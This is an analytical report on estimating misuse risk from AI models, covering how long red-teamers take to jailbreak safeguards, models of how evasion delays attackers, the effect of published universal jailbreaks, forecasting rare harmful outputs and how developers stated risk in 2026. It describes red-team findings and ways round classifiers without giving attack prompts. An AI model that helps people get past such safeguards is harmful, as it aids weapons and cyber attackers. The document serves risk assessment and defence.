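The rows don't form a single trend because the domains and the experts' tasks differ. In the 10-minute test of the earlier system, the experts found and applied an already public weakness, while the later system required them to develop a new method. The third and fourth rows show that a single model can have very different times in different domains, so "hours to jailbreak" should be reported with its domain.

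The experts' access also matters. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policies and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in, none of which an outside attacker would have. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones. In the comparison described earlier, FAR.AI failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol. An expert time therefore depends on the system, the team and the team's level of access.

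Developers' own reports often measure effort in other ways. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor, in A100 equivalents) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and four private organisations attacked the model for more than a month. The best jailbreak from the automated searches solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of its automated testing, and says that four private organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that yielded help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then addressed them.

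These totals indicate how thoroughly OpenAI searched, but they can't be converted into a chance per attacker. GPU-hours measure computing time rather than attackers' time, and OpenAI points out that more efficient search methods find more per GPU-hour. "Four organisations for more than a month" leaves out how many people took part and how many hours they worked. With those two numbers, a reader could at least calculate an upper limit on successes per expert-hour, as for the February challenge.

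Estimating the chance that an attacker succeeds requires knowing how long attackers keep trying, as well as a good measurement of how long experts take to get past the safeguards. If a novice needs 50 hours to get past them, novices who give up after 20 hours will fail and those willing to spend 500 will succeed. Clymer and colleagues base their whole model on this comparison between the time needed and the time attackers are willing to spend.

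### From evasion time to a chance of success

Clymer and colleagues limit their model to novices, whom they define as people with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. The model has four inputs.

The first is the safeguard evasion cost curve, which records how long it takes to get a given number of harmful requests fulfilled. The red team produces it as described earlier, under rules that make the task easier than it is for real attackers. Red-teamers can take the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, and can submit answers repeatedly, within a rate limit, and see a score each time. A separate team works out how long it takes to get around a ban, and experts judge the illegal methods that the team cannot try. The developer then combines the individual curves and extends them beyond the hours tested to obtain E(r), the total time spent evading safeguards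 to get r requests fulfilled.

The second is the time-cost curve, which gives the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. Threat experts draw one curve, p_none(t), for a world without the assistant and a higher one, p_pre(t), for an assistant without safeguards, using tests of what the model can do.

The third input is f(t), the distribution of time that attackers will invest, which Clymer and colleagues call "willingness to pay". It also comes from experts. The last input is Q, the number of harmful requests a novice would make per unit of time if nothing blocked them.

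Equation 4 of the paper combines these to produce the curve for the assistant with safeguards:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker reaches request number r at time r/Q, with a chance of success p_pre(r/Q). With safeguards, the same attacker reaches the same point later by the evasion time, E(r), so the equation shifts each point on the unprotected curve to the right by that amount. In this model, safeguards only delay attackers, and some attackers give up before they succeed.

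To find the average chance of success per attempt, the developer weights the new curve by how many attackers invest each amount of time:

average chance per attempt = ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The chance that a determined attacker succeeds is the per-attacker figure, p in the earlier formula a × p × D. The marginal risk, which Clymer and colleagues call the uplift, is the annual risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the annual risk without any assistant.

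Equation 2, for the risk without any assistant, contains a mistake as printed. It uses p_pre, the curve for an assistant without safeguards, but according to the text it should use p_none. With p_pre, the uplift would be negative for any safeguards that work at all, because the model would subtract the risk of an unprotected assistant from the risk of a protected one.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the parts of the estimate combine. Suppose 60% of attackers give up after one month, 30% after three months and 10% after a year. Suppose also that an unimpeded novice makes 30 harmful requests a month.

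Now suppose each request needs its own bypass, which takes three days, or a tenth of a month. Ninety requests that used to take three months now take twelve, because the bypasses add nine months. So an attacker who works for a year gets only as far as an unhindered one would in three months, and an attacker who works for one month gets only as far as an unhindered one would in about a week.

In a second version, the attacker spends a single week finding a universal jailbreak and then uses it for every request.

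| Time invested | Share of attempts | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Safeguards, new bypass for each request | Safeguards, one universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% | 4.9% |
| Average chance per attempt | | 0.08% | 0.92% | 0.13% | 0.82% |

With 20 attempts a year and 5,000 deaths per success, the averages correspond to 80 expected deaths a year without the assistant and 920 with an assistant that has no safeguards, an uplift of 840. Safeguards remove most of that uplift when every request needs a new bypass, leaving 130 expected deaths a year, an uplift of 50. When one universal jailbreak is enough, expected deaths are 820 a year, an uplift of 740.

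The difference is whether an attacker has to spend time on evasion repeatedly or only once, which matters for the expert times above. Clymer and colleagues count a project as an attempt only if it lasts at least two weeks. Seven hours is about 9% of two 40-hour weeks and little more than 1% of three months' full-time work. If a novice could do what AISI's experts did, and had to do it only once, the curve would barely move. AISI expects a novice to take far longer, but even a week's delay changes little in the example.

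Rapid patching could force an attacker to keep finding new jailbreaks instead of relying on one. In the red-team tests, the hypothetical developer patches its models after every three fulfilled requests as well as every 24 hours, because experts judge that a novice couldn't make use of more than three a day. Otherwise, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could work through the entire set of requests before the next update, which a real novice would have no reason to do. Patching only helps if the developer notices the jailbreak, so one that the classifiers miss and nobody reports will keep working.

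In the version of the example with a new bypass for each request, the 10% of attackers who persist for a year account for 77% of the average chance of success, up from 54% without safeguards. This is because delay makes less patient attackers give up first. The estimate therefore depends largely on the most patient attackers, about whom experts have the least evidence.

### Testing the assumptions

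Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. Three matter most for estimating the chance that a given attacker succeeds.

These estimates assume that attempts are independent, but one published jailbreak can help every attacker at once. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.13% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.026 a year whether the attempts are independent or all succeed or fail together. But the chance of at least one success is about 2.6% if they are independent and only 0.13% if they are fully correlated. Sharing a jailbreak also raises each attacker's own chance of success, which raises the expected number.

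The example assumes the same number of attempts with or without the assistant, which seems doubtful because people who would never have started such a project might do so once help was available. If the assistant raised the number of attempts from 20 to 30 a year, expected deaths would rise from 130 to 195 and the uplift from 50 to 115, even if the chance of success per attempt stayed the same. Safeguards could also reduce the number of attempts by deterring people. Estimating that number is a separate problem, which belongs with estimating annual deaths.

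In this risk model, the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, which leaves out some of what safeguards do. A developer may report a user to the police, which ends an attempt instead of delaying it, and some bypasses make the assistant's answers worse, so the risk model could overstate the risk. It could also understate it, because an attacker can buy a working jailbreak instead of spending time searching for one. FAR.AI put the price of a reliable jailbreak at under $300 for two leading models. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by giving red-teamers a budget to buy jailbreaks, and by having the developer buy them off the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice.

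The assumption that attackers make the same requests however long evasion takes causes another weakness in Equation 4. If each bypass in the example took ten days instead of three, an attacker who worked for a year would have a 0.24% chance of success, compared with 0.5% with no assistant. The safeguarded assistant would then appear to prevent attacks by wasting attackers' time. Some attackers might waste time this way, but a sensible one would go back to working without the assistant. It would be more cautious to use the higher of the two curves at each point.

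Clymer and colleagues consider an uncertain model generally more helpful than none, but advise caution wherever the conclusion is sensitive to its details. Choosing cautious values throughout could produce an evaluation that keeps "crying wolf" and burdens companies for no benefit. They also think this kind of argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen too quickly for a developer to respond. These harms probably include a good deal of cybercrime.

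### When a jailbreak becomes public

An estimate of the chance that an attacker succeeds may be accurate at launch but wrong a few months later. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak and the safeguards suddenly stop working.

Simulated novices start their attempts at random times. Before the jailbreak appears, each novice's chance of success rises along the slow curve, p_post. Afterwards it rises along the fast curve, p_pre, starting from the point that matches the progress already made. For example, a novice who has taken four months to make the progress an unhindered novice would make in one continues from the one-month point on p_pre. The simulation repeats this many times and averages the risk.

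In the run that Clymer and colleagues present, the annualised risk begins to rise soon after the jailbreak appears but takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, because attackers still need time to do the rest of the work. The developer's promise to respond within one month would therefore be enough.

The three months come from example parameters, not from data, and the one-month promise is arbitrary too, as Clymer and colleagues say. Their simulation pseudo-code also appears to double-count the progress made before the jailbreak. If the published run used this code unchanged, it overstated the risk, and the true delay would be longer. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many attempts people make or when they start, which is more worrying. News of a method that works on a leading model would surely attract some new attackers, who would shorten the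 delay. If the harm took only days to bring about, a month would be far too slow whatever the simulation's result.

### Who counts as an attacker

The chance of success per attacker depends as much on who is counted as an attacker as on the safeguards. In the February challenge, it was 1 in 85 among people who had passed a question and 1 in 3,490 among everyone who tried. Participants overall spent about 43 minutes each on average, so most of them were presumably curious rather than determined.

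The chance of success can be averaged over committed attackers or over everyone who asks for help. Both rates give the same expected number of successes, provided each is multiplied by the size of its own group. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with a weapon, and 20 of them are making a real attempt, each with a 0.13% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.026 a year, or about 1 in 38,000 for each of the 1,000 people. Multiplying the committed attackers' 0.13% by all 1,000 people gives 1.3 successes a year, which is 50 times too high. Multiplying 1 in 38,000 by the 20 committed attackers gives a figure 50 times too low, and this error is harder to spot because the result looks reassuring.

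The two-week minimum excludes people who are merely curious, but Clymer and colleagues' definition of a novice also excludes anyone with expertise, more money or an organisation behind them. OpenAI's biological threat models cover a wider range of attackers, including lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders. A single average would not describe any of these classes, because a rare group with trained staff might have a chance of success hundreds of times higher than a novice's. It makes more sense to state a separate chance for each class of attacker, along with the time and money its members are assumed to have.

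Developers can observe only accounts, not the attackers using them. One attacker may spread a project over several accounts, none of which looks alarming, and OpenAI includes this possibility in its cyber threat model. Conversely, a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models may send thousands of customers' requests through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the rest. When companies don't do this, the number of banned accounts is a poor guide to how many attackers there were or what share of them the developer stopped.

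## Stating the risk of a model release

A per-attacker risk covers one attacker's project, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know the chance that any attacker succeeds while the model is available. If attackers succeed independently, the repeated-attempt formula gives this chance, with attackers in place of queries. In the earlier worked example, 20 attempts at 0.13% each gave a 2.6% chance of at least one success. Deciding which attempts to count is harder than the calculation, because the answer depends on what "the release" includes.

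### Fixing the scope

A per-release probability is too vague to use until its author specifies the model version, the access channels, the user base, the period covered and the event being counted. A complete statement might read: "There is a 2.6% probability that someone using version 2 of the model, through our public app with classifiers running, will carry out at least one successful biological attack in the 12 months after launch."

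A risk figure for a model release has to specify the safeguards as well as the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so they need separate figures. Safeguards also change after launch, so a probability calculated at launch may be out of date within months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), for example, describes repeated changes to the company's classifiers to make them more robust and cheaper to run.

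Different access channels can have different safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers screen most use of its stronger models for help with biological and chemical weapons, but one life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also have them. Claude Gov, a product for people with US security clearances, doesn't require the classifiers. These groups probably contain few attackers, because someone has vetted them. Still, Anthropic lists theft of an exempt customer's access key as one way an attacker could get sustained help.

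A developer can also overlook a channel. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic published its February risk rating for known biological and chemical weapons during that period. It retroactively raised the rating after discovering the gap, though to no higher than "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Even an accurate measurement of the classifiers' performance would not have captured the risk from a channel where they were off.

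The number of attackers depends on the user base. Opening a model to ten times as many people may attract fewer than ten times as many attackers, since the most determined ones may have signed up first. An analyst should therefore estimate the number of attempts directly instead of scaling it with customer numbers.

"Risk of the release" could mean the probability that at least one user of the model carries out a successful attack, or how much the model raises the probability of a successful attack. The two differ because some attackers would succeed without the model. In the worked example, an attempt without any assistant had a 0.08% chance of success, so 20 attempts gave a 1.6% chance of at least one success. With the safeguarded assistant, that chance was 2.6%, so the model added 1.0 percentage point.

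### Three months, two years or no end date

If attackers make 20 attempts in each year that the model is available, and each attempt has the same 0.13% chance of success, the annual risk stays constant but the total risk grows the longer the model is available.

| Time available | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 | 0.65% |
| 1 year | 20 | 2.6% |
| 2 years | 40 | 5.1% |

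The two-year release has almost eight times the total risk of the three-month one. A limit of 1% per release would allow the shorter release and forbid the longer one. But a developer that replaced its model every three months with an equally risky one would make eight releases in two years, all within the limit, and the public would face the same 5.1% total risk.

Withdrawing a model doesn't always clearly end its release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* is about a model that the company returned to service after reviewing a report of how to bypass its safeguards. An analyst could count that as one release with a break or as two releases, and should say which.

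An open-weight release has no end date, because anyone can download and keep the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Taking down the original file doesn't remove the copies, so a per-release probability needs an artificial horizon, such as ten years. Even if the safeguards kept working, 200 attempts over ten years would give a 23% chance of at least one success. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards. In the example, each attempt using an assistant without safeguards has a 0.92% chance of success, which raises the ten-year figure to 84%. Both figures assume that attackers keep using the same model, although many would move on to better ones. The expected number of deaths from an open-weight release belongs in the annual estimate.

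Theft can have the same effect on a closed model. Anthropic judges it unlikely that a thief would make a version without safeguards widely available. If that happened, the planned withdrawal date would no longer limit the risk.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

A longer release also means more queries, which may expose rare failures that never appeared in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, propose a way to predict such failures. They point out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

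The method depends on the fact that a model may respond differently each time it receives the same query. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that one response to it shows the behaviour in question, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous substance. If a model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, but a test that samples one response will probably record a refusal.

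Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk for n queries with elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n:

- *Worst-query risk* is the largest of these probabilities.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one response shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i).

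If every p_i is the same, aggregate risk reduces to the repeated-attempt formula. Two invented sets of 10,000 queries show how the measures differ.

| Measure | Every query at 1 in 100,000 | One query at 60%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 60% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 9.5% | 60% |

With a million queries instead of 10,000, the aggregate risk in the middle column would be almost 100%, although no single query would work reliably. Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk could be high even when no query had a high elicitation probability.

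The largest elicitation probabilities account for much of the risk, and a small test is unlikely to include them. A set of 1,000 queries says little directly about the most dangerous query in 100,000. Jones and colleagues estimate it by extrapolating the tail of the distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a score falls roughly in a straight line:

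log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper has the opposite sign for b here, apparently by mistake.) They then convert this score back to get the forecast for p.

Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. If that continues, −log p will be about 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, which gives forecast worst-query risks of 0.2% and 1.7%.

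To test this, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without refusal training generate 100,000 queries for each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for much larger sets. They also tried a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

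| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This share was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back.

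The 72% figure makes these results look more reassuring than they are. If that share and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of those misses probably involved very small probabilities, since the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02. But a developer with a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones, and the method doesn't yet provide an uncertainty range.

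As a shortcut, most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 responses per query and checked whether each contained a keyword that marks a useful answer. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the largest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

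Applying the method to a real release would require extrapolating much further than the experiments did. They covered at most three powers of ten, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they noticed in a related experiment that overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. They also assume that queries after release resemble those in the test. Attackers who learn from refusals break that assumption, and the method does not predict new kinds of bypass.

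The method counts harmful answers rather than successful attacks, so an aggregate risk of 99% for a release would mean only that the model will almost certainly give someone at least one harmful answer. A developer can use the method to learn that a failure that did not appear in testing will probably occur after release. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the largest elicitation probability after launch to forecast how much longer a release can continue at low risk. The developer would then keep correcting the forecast with data from real traffic.

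### Attackers who succeed together

Multiplying the chances that each response or attacker fails assumes that the failures are independent. They can be when a model samples responses separately, but not when attackers share a universal jailbreak.

Suppose 1,000 attackers try to use a model for extortion during its release. There is a 2% chance that a universal jailbreak circulates, in which case half of them succeed, and otherwise none do. Each attacker therefore has a 1% chance of success, and the expected number of successes is 10. But there is a 98% chance of no successes and a 2% chance of about 500. An analyst who treats the attackers as independent gets the same expected number, but calculates a 99.996% chance of at least one success, with around 10 very likely. This mistakes a rare disaster for a steady problem.

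Dependence has less effect on the chance of at least one success when success is unlikely even with a jailbreak. In the example of a two-year release with 40 attempts, if there is a 10% chance that a universal jailbreak is available throughout, and it would raise each attacker's chance of success from 0.13% to 0.82%, then averaging those two chances first and treating attackers as independent gives a 7.7% chance of at least one success. The correct method is to calculate the two cases separately and then average the results, which gives 7.4%. But the correct method nearly doubles the estimated chance of two or more successes, from 0.29% to 0.54%, which would matter to a government that has to be ready for several attacks at once.

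The size of the effect depends on how often a good jailbreak is public and for how long. In its May 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic said it was most concerned about universal jailbreaks that yield detailed and accurate answers. It expected such jailbreaks to be publicly known on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since the new classifiers had launched, but it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones that testers had found privately.

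One day in ten adds up to 73 days over two years, and the effect of those days depends on whether they are consecutive. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. Scattered single days would give such a person only interrupted help, while 73 consecutive days could help every attacker active at the time with much of the work. A developer should therefore record how long each jailbreak lasted as well as the share of days affected. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues, described earlier, models how quickly risk rises after a jailbreak is published.

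Attackers can also share a jailbreak within a small group. Anthropic thinks they are unlikely to sell one on the black market, since the seller would have to find buyers who wouldn't report it for a bounty. Many of the jailbreaks Anthropic knows about exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one jailbreak may also block others that nobody has reported.

### Why release figures don't add up

Attackers can choose between models, so adding up developers' risk figures can count the same attempt more than once. Suppose five models are available for a year, and each developer assumes that all 20 attempts will use its own model. If each attempt has a 0.13% chance of success whichever model is used, all five developers correctly calculate a 2.6% chance of at least one success. Adding their figures gives 13%, but there are still only 20 attempts, so if each attacker uses one model, the true chance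 is 2.6%.

Now suppose one of the five models has weaker safeguards, which give each attacker a 0.82% chance of success. If all the attackers find this out and choose that model, the annual risk is about 15%, and better safeguards on the other four would not lower it. Withdrawing the weak model would reduce the risk only to 2.6%, because the attackers would move to another model.

Attackers might also combine models. In an earlier example, a model answered nine of the ten questions a project needed but never the tenth. Another model might answer the tenth, so the two releases together could allow an attack that neither would allow alone. Adding their separate risks could then underestimate the total risk.

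Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) provides some evidence on which models attackers use. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one involved a Fable or Mythos model. This is consistent with attackers preferring models with weaker safeguards, but it doesn't show that they do, because Fable and Mythos were newer and Anthropic could report only the misuse it caught.

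One way to avoid double-counting is to make a single estimate for everything attackers can use, starting with the number of attackers instead of the number of models. A developer can do this for its own models, but attackers can also use other developers' models.

### Marginal risk and small steps

Developers often deal with this problem by assessing only the risk their release adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this marginal-risk approach with the usual practice in safety-critical industries, where analysts apply a fixed criterion to the risk that remains after safeguards. It finds that AI developers use inconsistent baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

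The choice of baseline can even change the sign of the result. In the table, the safeguarded model's annual risk of 2.6% comes from the worked example, and the figures for the other two models are invented.

| Baseline | Annual risk in the baseline | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 1.6% | +1.0 percentage point |
| The developer's previous model | 2.5% | +0.1 points |
| A competitor's model | 2.8% | −0.2 points |

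Comparisons with other models help show how much risk a release adds. When Anthropic reviewed the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, it found that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic therefore had good reason to think that this use of Fable 5 gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But every other developer whose model was tested could make the same argument, and the owner of the vulnerable software is no safer because many models can produce the exploit.

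The baseline also moves with each release. Suppose the annual risk from a developer's newest model is 0.10%, and the developer's policy allows any release that adds no more than 0.05 percentage points to the previous model's annual risk. After ten releases that each add the full amount, the annual risk is 0.60%, six times the starting level, even though every release complied with the policy. At one release every three months, this would take two and a half years. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and warn that competition can make it worse when developers measure themselves against each other's latest models.

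A fixed baseline would prevent this. If the same developer compared every release with the original 0.10% and allowed a total increase of 0.10 points, the third step would exceed the limit. European transport regulation has a stricter rule, GAMAB (a French acronym), under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Because the permitted increase is zero, small increases cannot accumulate unless the measurements are wrong.

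### How developers stated the risk in 2026

Anthropic's system cards assess one new model at a time, while its Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months, cover all its models, including those it uses only internally. In February 2026, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons, and as low, with substantial uncertainty, for novel ones.

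Anthropic applied each rating to both the marginal risk from its own models and the absolute risk if every AI developer had similar models and practices. Those quantities could differ a great deal, so a rating that fits both must cover a wide range. One reader might take "very low" to mean one chance in 1,000 a year, and another might take it to mean one in a million. The rating describes the current situation and has no stated time period, so neither reader can check their interpretation.

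The August edition covers events up to 15 July 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the edition leaves cyber attacks out of its core threat models, so it doesn't rate the residual risk of cyber misuse.

Statements about single models tend to describe capabilities. Before launching Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This claim about marginal capability is not enough to determine the release's risk, because a model no more capable than an existing one can still add risk if more people can use it.

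Other statements report whether a model has crossed a threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examines Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs for a novel weapon. MCNAIR objects that much of the evidence may come from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. If ten randomly chosen experts all agreed with Anthropic, the chance that the next one would disagree could still be as high as 26%, by the same method as the rule of three. With three experts, it could be as high as 63%.

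Crossing a threshold doesn't determine the level of risk. According to hugobowne's summary in *Section 2*, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed its threshold for known weapons, but still concluded that catastrophic risks were low. Both findings can be true because safeguards can reduce the risk, so a reader who knows only that the model crossed the threshold can't tell how much risk remains. OpenAI also described GPT-6 Astra by capability level. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's release in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

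| Statement | Scope | Form | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report, February | All its models | Ratings in words | Current, with updates planned every three to six months |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, August | All its models | Ratings in words, with some numerical ranges | Events to 15 July, with one range per decade |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8 | One model | Comparison with its most capable model | Assessment before release |
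| Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.1 | One model | Threshold not crossed | Assessment before release |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, August | One model | Capability level not ruled out | Assessment before release |

The numerical ranges in the August edition concern novel weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance of an attempt at 1% to 10% for each threat actor, and the chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 at 1% to 10%. If an attempt succeeds, Anthropic puts the chance that someone uses the weapon or it escapes at 5% to 20% per decade. thezvi considers the estimates for attempts and use too low given history, and asks whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much the AI helps.

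The three ranges are stated per actor, per attempt and per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per actor, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500, a 400-fold difference. Only the last range has a stated period, so the product is not clearly a risk per decade. It isn't a risk per release either, since nothing in it depends on how long any model stays available. To get a total, a reader would also have to assume a number of threat actors. With 10, the range is roughly 0.005% to 2%.

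## Estimating expected deaths per year

Expected deaths per year is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the number of deaths per success. Safeguard tests mainly help estimate the chance of success. Analysts estimate the other two factors from historical cases and expert judgement, so a developer can spend heavily on red-teaming and still have an annual figure that is uncertain by a factor of 100 or more.

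Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through such a product for one kind of attack, in which a lone individual or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The report, from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person. It compares a baseline without further AI progress to a future in which AI has gained certain capabilities and nobody has added safeguards, so it doesn't estimate residual risk.

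### The six factors in Righetti's model

Righetti multiplies six factors. He estimates the first four separately for three groups of people. The table gives his central estimates for the baseline and his rating of the evidence for each factor.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
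| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Low |
| Share of those who would also overcome real-world obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% | Medium |
| People who would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Low |
| Chance that an attack kills at least 10,000 people | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

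The number of people is the easiest to estimate. About 2,600 people a year earn a US doctorate that involves relevant laboratory work. Righetti multiplies this by 16 to include people who graduated in earlier years, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The result is roughly 100,000, which he raises to 150,000 after checking it against private sources.

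Experts disagreed strongly about who could succeed in the laboratory. Some told Righetti that even a PhD would struggle with a virus outside their specialty, and others that most novices could manage. Righetti also assumes that of people who try for a month, 32% continue for three months and 8% for a year. In a survey he draws on, those who would continue for at least a year account for 63% of STEM graduates' expected successes, so this estimate also depends heavily on the most patient attackers.

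Righetti has no direct data on how often attackers overcome real-world challenges, such as avoiding the police, so he looks at comparable cases. In a database of terrorist attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, 10 of 48 individuals who sought biological agents got them. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 sophisticated heists, which he treats as an upper limit. Only 2 of 32 post-war plots to assassinate a US president even injured the target, which he treats as a lower limit. He adjusts his estimate upwards because anyone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably more capable than the average plotter. His summary tables label this factor as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.

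The attempt rate is the only factor expressed per year, and any uncertainty in it carries over fully to the annual estimate. Righetti found about two comparable cases in 30 years, which suggests 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates per year. If such attempts were as common as known plots by Americans against their president, the rate would be nearer 0.1. Public records probably miss some attempts. They show about one US incident involving the poison ricin every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. His range for STEM graduates is 0.003 to 0.3 attempts per million per year, a factor of 100.

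Righetti estimates the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic by multiplying three probabilities: a 40% chance that any known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds to 20%.

He bases deaths per epidemic on natural pandemics, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. The last two factors are not fully consistent, because an epidemic counts once it has killed 10,000 people, but his range gives little weight to death tolls below 100,000. This probably makes the annual figure slightly too high.

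### Attempts, chances and the effect of AI

The next table regroups the first four factors into attempts per year and a chance of success per attempt, for the baseline and for Righetti's first AI scenario. This assumes that people who could succeed are as likely to try as others in their group.

| Group | Attempts per year, baseline | With AI | Chance per attempt, baseline | With AI | Attacks per 1,000 years, baseline | With AI |
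|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.045 | 0.045 | 13% | 27% | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| STEM graduates | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.33% | 3.6% | 2.0 | 43.6 |
| Others | 2 | 4 | 0.033% | 0.33% | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| Total | 2.6 | 5.2 | | | 8.7 | 68.8 |

In the baseline, PhDs make fewer than 2% of the attempts but carry out about 70% of the attacks. With AI, STEM graduates carry out most of them. An analyst who counted only attempts would miss this shift, because attempts only double while attacks rise almost eightfold. An attempt here means at least a month of effort, whereas Clymer and colleagues set their threshold at two weeks. An analyst therefore can't safely combine one model's number of attempts with the other's chance of success.

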